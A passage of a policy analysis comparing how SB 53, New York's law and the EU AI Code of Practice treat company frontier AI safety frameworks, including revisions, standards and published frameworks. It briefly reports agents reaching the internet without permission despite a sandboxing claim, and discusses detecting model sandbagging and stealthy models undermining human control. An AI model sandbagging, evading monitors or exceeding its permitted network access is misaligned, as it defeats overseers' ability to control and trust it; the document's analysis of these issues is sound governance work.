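SB 53 was in force by February 2026, but its 30-day justification rule applies only to a developer's frontier AI framework. Anthropic publishes a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. According to a footnote in version 3.4, the policy does not use "catastrophic risk" in the statutory sense. On this view, Anthropic could rewrite the policy's commitments without triggering the 30-day rule, unless the compliance framework incorporated them.

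The attorney general could reply that the statutory definition depends on what a document does, not on its title, and that the voluntary policy contains protocols for managing the risk of biological weapons. But the law requires a developer to have "a" framework, and Anthropic has clearly identified which document that is. Anthropic's statements in the voluntary policy must still be truthful, because the ban on misleading statements covers any statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

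Anthropic (2026) changed its framework and published its reasons the same day. Its current policy requires the board to approve any revision and the company to publish it by the day it takes effect, a stricter deadline than California's 30 days.

#### What counts as a material change?

A smaller revision shows how hard it can be to identify a material change. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old wording focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Under the new wording, a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists in developing such a weapon from start to finish. Anthropic considers this a clarification. It released the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, two days after the revision, according to MCNAIR's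 *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*.

A model that greatly speeds up an expert team without replacing its best specialist might have met the old threshold but would not meet the new one. If a company made the same edit to its SB 53 framework, a court should probably treat it as material, because it could change which models get stronger safeguards. But a company that sincerely thought it was only explaining its original meaning might not publish a justification. The Code avoids this problem by requiring a changelog entry for every update, however small.

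### Loosening a rule without revising it

A marginal-risk clause lets a developer depart from its own framework's requirements. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

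A developer that relies on such a clause has not modified its framework, so SB 53's justification rule arguably does not apply. The public would then learn of the change only if the framework required an announcement, as OpenAI's clause did, or if the transparency report revealed it.

Companies do sometimes follow strict rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of a model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards that its framework required at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This is the company's own account, and the Hugging Face break-in had given it other reasons for caution, so the framework may not have been the only cause of the delay.

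### Should the law restrict weakening?

Anthropic defends its February revision by arguing that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. The overall risk could then be higher than if that company had not paused.

The argument depends on rivals continuing at the same speed and on the cautious company's research doing more good than its models do harm. Both are possible, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. Anthropic acknowledges this by calling the situation a collective action problem and recommending that third parties govern all relevant developers. It also says the situation has not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before it had been tested by competition.

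Developers also need some freedom to revise their frameworks. A test may turn out to measure nothing useful, or a safeguard may block vaccine research without stopping attackers. If the law made every commitment permanent, companies would make fewer commitments and have even more reason to write vague frameworks.

A legislature could remove the advantage of a last-minute change by letting developers strengthen a framework immediately but making any weakening take effect only 30 days after publication. In the June example, the company would have had to publish its reasons and then wait until at least 10 July, which would give outside biologists and the attorney general time to object. The rule would delay a company with a good reason by only a month, but it would need an exception for urgent corrections, and courts would sometimes have to decide whether a reworded threshold was weaker than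 the old one.

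## Standards and the state of the art

Critics can judge a weakened framework more easily if they can compare it with an outside standard. California and New York require developers to explain how they use such standards. The Code instead requires signatories to keep up with the best methods available.

### Item 1 of the state laws

Item 1 of SB 53 concerns "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into the framework (§22757.12(a)(1), in AGORA's copy). New York's law has the same item (§1421(1)(a), in the New York State Senate's text) and, as it usually does, requires detail.

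Neither law defines the three terms. A national standard presumably comes from a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An international standard comes from a body such as ISO or the IEC, which bring together national standards organisations.

An industry-consensus best practice needs no official author, but the word "consensus" must mean something beyond "best practice". ISO's rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. If five leading developers gave outside testers 20 days with each model and a sixth firmly refused, there would arguably be no consensus under this definition. The most reluctant large developer could therefore prevent a good practice from qualifying.

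The documents that a developer is most likely to cite include:

| Document | Kind | Covers | Omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | National | How an organisation governs, maps, measures and manages AI risks of any kind | Tests for dangerous capabilities |
| NIST Generative AI Profile (2024) | National | Twelve risks, including easier access to CBRN information | Loss of control as a separate risk |
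| NIST guidelines on misuse of dual-use foundation models (second draft, 2025) | National, draft | Deliberate misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, and theft of models | Harm that no person intends |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | International | An AI management system: policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits | Catastrophic risks and capability thresholds |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | International | General guidance on managing AI risk | The same |
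| ISO/IEC 27001 (2022) | International | Information security management | Threats specific to model weights, such as self-exfiltration |
| EN 18286 (2026) | European | Quality management for providers of AI systems | The duties of frontier model providers |
| Frontier Model Forum technical reports (2025) | Industry | Capability tests, thresholds, mitigations and outside assessment | Danger levels that bind its members |

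The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its reports are the closest to the subject of a frontier AI framework, but they are the work of the companies that the laws regulate. The official standards are mostly about how to run an organisation. None of the documents sets a test score above which a model is too dangerous to release.

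NIST's documents are voluntary guidance, so a developer might argue that no national standard for frontier models exists. The attorney general could answer that the legislature must have meant something by "national standards" and that NIST's work is the obvious candidate.

Item 1 probably does not require a developer to adopt any standard. Under California's §22757.12(c)(4), developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make their transparency reports match or exceed industry best practices. That provision concerns a different document from the framework, but it suggests that the legislature did not intend to make best practice compulsory. New York left the provision out.

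### How the Code's yardstick moves

The Code has no item on standards. It measures signatories against current knowledge, using three terms that Samwald and colleagues define in its glossary:

- "Best practice" is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the methods that best assess and mitigate that risk "at any given point in time".
- "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
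- "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

The Framework, the model evaluations, and the methods for modelling and estimating risk must be at least state of the art. The safeguards only have to be "appropriate", so a signatory may be able to defend an ordinary output filter as best practice.

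Recital (a) limits this freedom, because appropriate measures will "often" have to be at least state-of-the-art unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. A signatory could rely on that exception for a model that fails every biology test even after fine-tuning, but could hardly do so for one that scores just below a tier.

The standard changes as methods improve. Suppose that in 2027 most providers look for sandbagging by reading a model's written reasoning, and one laboratory then shows that probes of the model's internal activity catch more of it. At that point, reading the reasoning is best practice and probes are the state of the art. By 2029 most providers use probes, and researchers have found a better method. A signatory that adopted probes in 2027 was ahead of its rivals, but if it has changed nothing since, it now falls short and Measure 1.3 requires it to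 update its Framework. In California, the same company could review its framework every year and keep the 2027 method.

Read literally, the definition requires the state of the art to go beyond best practice, so a method would lose that status once every provider accepted it as the best, even if nobody had invented anything better. If every signatory complied by using that method, they could all end up in breach. The AI Office should treat a method as state-of-the-art while nothing better is available. Recital (i), which calls for the Code to be interpreted in light of its purpose, supports that reading.

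The newest method is not always the right one, since a newly published technique may fail when others try it. A signatory may choose an older or cheaper method if it can show that the method is suitable and, where the Code requires it, still state-of-the-art. Under recital (f), a more efficient alternative with equal or better safety results counts as advancing the state of the art. The signatory must keep a record of why it chose the methods it relies on and show it to the AI Office on request (Measure 10.1).

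### Harmonised standards under Article 55

Under the AI Act, the Code is a temporary solution. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice "until a harmonised standard is published" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A harmonised standard is one that a European standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request.

Following such a standard gives a company a legal advantage that following the Code does not. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that complies with the standard gets a "presumption of conformity". According to the European Commission, the authorities must then prove that the company has not met the law's requirements. Article 40 of the Act (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*) extends this presumption to general-purpose models, as far as the standard covers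 their providers' duties.

No harmonised standard covers Article 55 yet. The Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern "high-risk AI systems", such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models.

The first standard from this work is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) explains that the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which applies to providers of high-risk systems. A frontier developer that follows EN 18286 therefore gains no presumption of conformity under Article 55.

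Work on the other standards has been slow. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the end of 2026. Two weeks earlier, the organisations' technical board had paused proposals for new AI standards outside the Commission's existing request, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The pause would have applied to any proposal for a frontier-model standard.

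The procedure may also change before anyone writes such a standard. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the one that governs European standards.

Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code "until" a relevant standard is published. If the first standard covers only cybersecurity, then under a literal reading providers could no longer rely on the Code for anything, including tests for biological weapons. The better reading is that the standard replaces the Code only on cybersecurity, because the presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers.

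### A framework that cites only ISO/IEC 42001

A hypothetical developer's framework has one sentence on standards: "We manage AI risk in accordance with ISO/IEC 42001." That standard covers how an organisation manages AI in general and contains nothing specific to catastrophic risk.

The sentence has two weaknesses under California law. First, it does not mention national standards or industry best practices, although the framework must describe the developer's approach to "all of the following". The developer could probably fix this by adding that it currently uses neither. Second, the sentence does not show the developer "incorporating" the standard into its framework. A frontier AI framework consists of protocols for catastrophic risks, so the standard has to play some part in those protocols. A certificate for the company's customer-service software would not be enough. The developer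 would probably satisfy item 1 if it added that it uses the standard's internal audits to check its biological tests. The law does not require the standard itself to mention biological weapons.

New York would require more. A detailed account should identify which parts of the standard the developer applies to which risks, and who checks the result. It should also make clear that the developer wrote its own thresholds, because the standard has none.

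Citing a standard also creates liability in both states. If the framework promises to follow ISO/IEC 42001 and the company skips an internal audit that the standard requires, the company has arguably failed to comply with its own framework. The framework should name the edition, or a later revision could leave the company unsure what it has promised. Readers may also be unsure, because members of the public would have to buy the standard from ISO to read it. If the company advertised "internationally certified protection against catastrophic risk", the attorney general could call that misleading, since certification does not involve testing for such protection.

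Recital (d) of the Code allows signatories to rely on international standards "to the extent they cover the provisions" of the chapter. ISO/IEC 42001 could help a signatory show that it has assigned responsibilities and resources under Commitment 8, but it would not supply risk tiers, a safety margin or state-of-the-art evaluations.

ISO/IEC 42001 would not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard did not fully match the Act. The EU left it out of its harmonised standards. A company that had not signed the Code could still cite the standard as evidence of orderly management, but it would need other evidence for most of its case under Article 55.

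### Does the industry write its own yardstick?

If the law judges companies by industry practice, they can weaken the requirement by behaving worse. They can also shape the official standards, because their employees help write them. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than ten people active in European AI standard-setting, found that industry outnumbers independent experts and civil society. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".

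Outsiders also struggle to see who shaped a standard. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, discusses a complaint that the public has no access to the agendas, minutes or membership of the European committee on AI standards. The EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards, but has not decided whether this extends to records of how the committee drafted them. In November, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

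These complaints concern standards for high-risk systems. A committee on frontier models could be even more lopsided, because only a few companies have trained such models and most of the experts work for those companies.

The usual reply, as with thresholds, is that regulators did not know enough to write the rules first. An agency that had tried to prescribe tests for biological weapons in 2023 would have been guessing. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, while most initiatives to manage AI risk remained voluntary. The laws could draw on those companies' experience.

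The reply is a good reason to have companies contribute their knowledge, but a poor reason to let them decide how much safety is enough. Existing practice may also be too weak to copy. In a foreword to Bengio and colleagues' report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature", with few quantitative benchmarks.

The circularity is worst in the state laws, because developers can cite a consensus best practice without any official having to approve it. The Commission, by contrast, sends observers to the standards committee and reviews each harmonised standard before giving it legal effect. The Code's "best practice" has the same defect as the state laws, since it depends on what providers accept. Its "state of the art" is harder for providers to control. If a university publishes a better test, a signatory cannot justify not using it on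 the grounds that no competitor does.

Companies can still influence the state of the art by keeping their methods secret. A laboratory that discovers a stricter test might not publish it, because the AI Office could then expect the laboratory to use it on every model. But a laboratory that already uses the test has a reason to publish it, since its competitors would then face the same expectation.

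Regulators can also look outside the AI industry. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 through legal analysis, notes how the commitment's measures reflect best practices in other safety-critical industries, and turns both into a checklist for providers. Looking to other industries works well for questions they faced long ago, such as who should supervise a risk officer. It is less help with testing whether a model is hiding its abilities, because no other industry has had to do that.

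### Could one document serve all three regimes?

A developer could already write a single document containing the ten state items in detail and everything Measure 1.1 requires. It could give the AI Office the full text and publish a redacted version. The main deterrent is that California could then penalise the developer for breaking promises it wrote only for the AI Office.

A common standard would make a single document easier to write. It could specify, for example, how long to spend eliciting a model's abilities, how to report the scores and how to calculate a safety margin. The Commission says that agreements between European and international bodies allow CEN to adopt an ISO standard in full. If ISO wrote a standard for frontier models, CEN adopted it at the Commission's request, and the Commission published the standard's reference, the same text would be an international standard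 under item 1 and a harmonised standard under Article 55.

Even then, following the standard would not guarantee compliance in California or New York. Both laws let only federal rules replace their own, and only for incident reporting (§22757.13(h) and (i) in California, §1422(8) and (9) in New York). A developer would still have to describe all ten items and keep its promises. In the EU, the presumption would extend only to the risks that the standard covered. A standard limited to the states' catastrophic risks would leave out harmful manipulation, for example, so the developer would need to show by other means that it had dealt with that risk.

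The three regimes would also still cover different models, though a common standard might reduce the differences in coverage. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must take into account similar thresholds in international standards (§22757.14(b)(1)).

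## What companies' published frameworks contain

Google appears to use a single framework for every regime. Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document for regulators and kept an older, voluntary policy.

### One document or two

On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major AI company to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic calls the plan its Frontier Compliance Framework and uses it for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be.

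Anthropic's compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary policy. In a July 2026 summary of its commitments, Anthropic lists three subjects for the voluntary policy's thresholds: chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers cyber offence, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation.

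OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. It names both California's law and the EU Code. For California it is the required frontier AI framework, but for the EU it is only the "publicly available summary" of a Safety and Security Framework. If it omits something that SB 53 requires, OpenAI therefore has a compliance problem in California, whereas a missing passage that the Code requires may be in the fuller text for the AI Office. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) adds that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach.

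Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of a policy that dates from May 2024, names no law, though a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement about SB 53. California doesn't require a framework to name the statute. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member tentatively welcomes the fact that Google does not seem to have written a separate compliance document, and calls the separation at the other two companies unnecessary.

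Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, dated 8 April, as a "significantly updated and more rigorous version" of the company's earlier Frontier AI Framework. xAI has also updated its policy since its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025.

Other companies have published frameworks that they may not be legally required to have. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve published policies, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All three easily pass the state laws' revenue test, so whether the laws cover them depends on how much computing power they have used to train their models. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes a safety index that grades AI companies. One part of it, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), compares eight developers but lists no framework for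 DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

OpenAI's use of two documents affects what the state can enforce. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the Preparedness Framework. Since May, anyone accusing OpenAI of breaking its SB 53 framework has had to point to a broken promise in the less specific governance framework or argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts. That argument has some support, because OpenAI writes that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices" and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of its governance.

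The best defence of separate documents is that a company can promise more in a voluntary policy if a mistake there does not cost it $1 million. But the promises that outsiders can check most easily are then in the voluntary policy, which is harder for the attorney general to enforce. Google has a single document, in which every firm promise may be enforceable. This gives it a reason to promise less, and its framework contains few firm promises.

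### The ten items in practice

The table compares three companies' commitments with the ten items of SB 53. The Anthropic column combines the company's descriptions of its compliance framework, voluntary policy and company-wide practices, so California could not enforce every entry in it.

| SB 53 item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Standards | Holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Approach "informed by" ISO 42001 and NIST's risk framework | Follows the goals of RAND's security levels; names no ISO or NIST standard |
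| 2. Thresholds | Tiers for each risk in the compliance framework; separate thresholds in the voluntary policy | Three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control | "Critical" levels for severe harm, "tracked" levels for significant harm |
| 3. Mitigations | Safeguards proportional to the risk | More mitigations if the remaining risk is unacceptable | Safeguards, tests of them, and a written safety case at critical levels |
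| 4. Review before use | Risk Reports cover whether to continue development and deployment | Written justification, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Approval by "the appropriate governance function" |
| 5. Third parties | Outside parties review Risk Reports | "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | "May engage relevant external actors", where appropriate |
| 6. Updates | Board approves changes to the voluntary policy | Assessment every 12 months; material changes published within 30 days | Review at least once a year |
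| 7. Model weights | Two-party controls, multi-factor authentication | Encryption, multi-party approval, detailed logs | Recommended security rises with the critical level |
| 8. Incidents | Compliance framework covers the response | Separate plan for triage, investigation and reporting | Passing references within post-release monitoring |
| 9. Governance | Responsible Scaling Officer and board | Board of the Irish subsidiary oversees EU risks | Three sentences; no named officer or committee |
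| 10. Internal use | Covers AI sabotage and loss of control | Covers internal models "in some cases" | Prior approval for high-risk internal uses of models at certain levels |

**Thresholds.** Neither OpenAI nor Google publishes a test score that would put a model over a threshold. OpenAI writes that it sets performance levels in advance, but its governance framework describes the tiers in words. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures that assistance against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a model might add little to what a novice could learn from today's chatbots but a great deal to what was available in 2021. SB 53 avoids the same problem by not counting other foundation models as public sources.

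Google likewise measures misuse against a world without generative AI, but its thresholds are vaguer. A model reaches the critical CBRN level if it gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", and the tracked level if the harm would be "significant but not severe". The GovAI post objects that Google does not explain the difference. A biologist who thought a model could contribute to 200 deaths would not know which level it had reached.

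A model reaches one of Google's research thresholds once the company has used the model to accelerate AI development and progress has sped up substantially from historical rates. By then, the acceleration the threshold is meant to control has already begun. Google partly addresses this weakness by setting "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, to warn it that a model may soon reach one.

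**Internal use.** Item 10 of SB 53 covers all catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI applies its governance framework to internal models only for that risk, and only "in some cases", which it doesn't identify. On its face, the framework would not cover an employee who used an unreleased model to design a pathogen. This entry in the table is the most open to challenge in California, because the framework seems to cover less than item 10 does.

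Google goes further for models that reach its thresholds for automated research or for stealth. It requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable before any high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building internal security infrastructure. Google relies on background checks and access restrictions to guard against misuse by its own staff, and considers further measures unnecessary for now.

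**Third parties.** OpenAI and Google both say that they "may" use outside experts. That is probably enough for California, where a developer could even state in its framework that it uses none. But both companies have signed the Code, so they must use independent evaluators unless an exception applies, whatever their public documents say. Anthropic's promise to have outsiders review its Risk Reports is firmer, but the GovAI post notes that it applies only under certain conditions.

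**Standards.** OpenAI says it was "informed by" ISO 42001, which is hard to disprove. It is much more precise about security, citing ISO 27001 certification and outside audits of its controls. An outsider could check whether the certificate exists and is current. The difference is probably because information security has mature standards and an established market of auditors, while frontier AI risk does not.

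**Incidents and governance.** Google covers incidents and governance very briefly. It mentions learning from incidents but does not use the term "critical safety incident" or explain who responds to one. On governance, it writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization". The GovAI post points out that Google doesn't specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

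Meta's earlier framework, version 1.1, was blunter. Meta promised to "stop development" of a model that reached the critical threshold if the company could not mitigate the risk. For items 2 to 4, this clearly links the threshold to safeguards and a decision. The lower thresholds, high and moderate, depended on how much a model would help someone carry out a particular threat scenario.

Google's framework allows it to count other companies' weak safeguards in favour of releasing a model. It ordinarily considers whether publicly available models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations". If so, it considers the added risk probably low. Three months after Google published this, the AI Office told signatories to use such reasoning only in exceptional circumstances.

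### Risks that companies added for the EU

The state definition of catastrophic risk does not cover harmful manipulation, but the Code requires companies to address it. OpenAI's two documents reflect this difference. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists the Preparedness Framework's risks as biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with long-range autonomy and nuclear and radiological threats as subjects for further research. Manipulation is not on that list, but it does appear in the governance framework, which OpenAI wrote partly for the Code.

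OpenAI has three tiers for each of the other risks but none yet for manipulation, the new category, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring a model after release works better than testing it beforehand, because influence operations depend on how people use the model. That may be right, but Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a measurable capability tier for manipulation. The public summary does not contain one, so the AI Office should expect to find it in the full Framework.

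Google has a threshold for manipulation, which it calls exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. The previous version of Google's framework, from September 2025, already covered this risk, and the company attributes its choice of risks to early research rather than to any law.

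Anthropic's December 2025 description of its compliance framework does not mention manipulation, but its July 2026 description does. The company may have added the risk to the framework between those dates, or it may only have described the framework more fully.

OpenAI's and Google's public documents cover nearly the same four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, manipulation and some form of loss of control. The Code requires signatories to cover these four. Neither document adds a fifth from the Code's open list, such as public mental health or discrimination. The full Framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office could contain more, but the public documents so far support the suspicion that signatories will treat the compulsory list as complete.

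OpenAI's governance framework also combines legal definitions. Its description of loss of control joins the Code's phrase about being unable to "direct, modify, or shut down a model" to SB 53's list of murder, assault, extortion and theft. However, the framework refers to more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together, so a chemical attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the statutory threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also writes that its term "systemic risks" includes catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

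### How researchers have scored the frameworks

The most detailed scoring study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, dates from December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks that companies had published after the 2024 Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each framework, they gave a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

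Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score any company achieved on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

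The peer ceiling helps answer the objection that frontier AI is too new for good risk management, because each practice that contributes to it had already been written down by at least one company. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and other industries. In risk analysis, even the best practices scored poorly, which suggests that the methods themselves are immature.

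Companies did worst in these areas:

- **Unknown risks.** Most scored near zero on commitments to look for dangers outside fixed categories such as CBRN and cyber offence.
- **Risk tolerance.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.
- **Loss of control.** Companies usually described research directions instead of safeguards.
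- **Independent oversight.** The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, although Anthropic scored 75%. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for involving internal auditors.

The researchers also criticised phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which companies used even when writing about pausing development. They concluded that the frameworks were more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold the companies to account.

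A company could score badly on all three criteria and still comply fully in California, because none of SB 53's ten items requires a numerical risk tolerance, an executive risk officer or a search for unknown risks. Low scores are a better warning of possible non-compliance for signatories to the Code, which requires them to look for further risks and define acceptance criteria, and which includes an independent risk officer in the arrangement it presumes to be sufficient. But the study assessed public documents, not the full Frameworks that signatories send to the AI Office.

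The researchers also acknowledge that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that many scores required judgement. A company may also do more or less than it writes down. For example, OpenAI wrote in its governance framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models cannot freely reach the internet. It published that sentence in late May, in or close to the week when one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

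More specific commitments do not always produce better information. According to GovAI's analysis of Anthropic's February revision, one argument for the change was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A framework with firm consequences may therefore score well and still encourage its developer to interpret test results in the model's favor. Independent evaluators would reduce that problem without making the commitments vaguer.

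### What has changed since the study

Frameworks change so often that scores soon become outdated. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026. Google, OpenAI and Meta have also published new documents since the study.

Google's April 2026 revision addresses some of the weaknesses the researchers identified. It makes misalignment, previously a separate, exploratory subject, part of a fuller risk process. If a model becomes stealthy enough that Google cannot rule out the model undermining human control, the company will assess that risk periodically. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. The threshold remains vague, and according to the GovAI post, Google does not specify which tests would show that a model had reached it.

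The revision also raised Google's recommended security for models with dangerous misuse capabilities from a level based on RAND's Security Level 2 to "2+". The new level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These defences include dedicated insider-risk teams and checks for tampering in training data.

OpenAI's governance framework makes some procedural improvements. Material changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI must record its reasons in a changelog. OpenAI also promises to document foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for accepting a risk. But neither OpenAI nor Google has defined acceptable risk with a number or another measurable condition, so one of the study's main criticisms still applies to both.

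The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines approached. It concluded that the documents still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. It called Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and praised its commitments to third-party audits. The index uses different criteria from the December study, so it cannot show how far the 18% median has moved.

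### Did the laws improve the documents?

Anthropic's account suggests that SB 53 mainly formalised existing practice. When it published its compliance framework, Anthropic wrote that much of the content reflected "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". It thought the law's benefit was to stop companies from quietly abandoning such commitments when their models became more capable or competition increased.

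The benefit covers only what a company puts in its compliance document, so it probably did not cover Anthropic's promise to pause, which the company dropped from its voluntary policy two months later.

OpenAI designed its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and kept the separate Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. This also suggests that the law led OpenAI to formalise its practices in a new document rather than rethink the Preparedness Framework.

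Even so, some of the new content is hard to explain without the laws. OpenAI added manipulation only to the document it wrote for regulators, and it assigned oversight of EU risks to the board of its Irish subsidiary. Google never mentions the Code, but it will review its framework early if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has "materially undermined" it, which closely follows Measure 1.3. Google's new security level covers insiders and non-state attackers, the two groups that every signatory's Security Goal must name. Google also tests whether a new version of a model is a "substantial modification", almost the same wording as SB 53.

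These similarities are strongest on procedure and weakest on technical judgement. Google might have added a threshold for stealthy models because of the Code, because its researchers were worried, or because its models were improving. The EU and California rules also arrived within months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The effects are easiest to separate for manipulation, which SB 53 gives a developer no reason to cover.

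Critics doubt that fuller documents make much difference to safety. Seth and Sankarapu write that SB 53 "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of the vetoed SB 1047, because it doesn't require a third party's judgement or the ability to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. They also count civil penalties among the losses, which is a slight overstatement because SB 53 has smaller ones. But they are right on their main point, that a developer can comply through its own statements and internal reviews.

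Anthropic now accepts part of this criticism. In June 2026 it said that transparency alone was no longer enough and proposed rules requiring developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's list of catastrophic risks is also wider than SB 53's, because it includes AI that automates its own research.

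New York's law will better test whether legal wording changes what companies write. OpenAI's governance framework, as published in May, names California and the EU but not New York. From 1 January 2027, New York will require OpenAI and Google to describe "in detail" how they handle each item. OpenAI should then have to specify the cases in which it covers internal models, and Google should have to identify its "appropriate governance function". If those passages become specific around the new year while the rest of the documents stay the same, the most likely reason will be New York's addition of "in detail".
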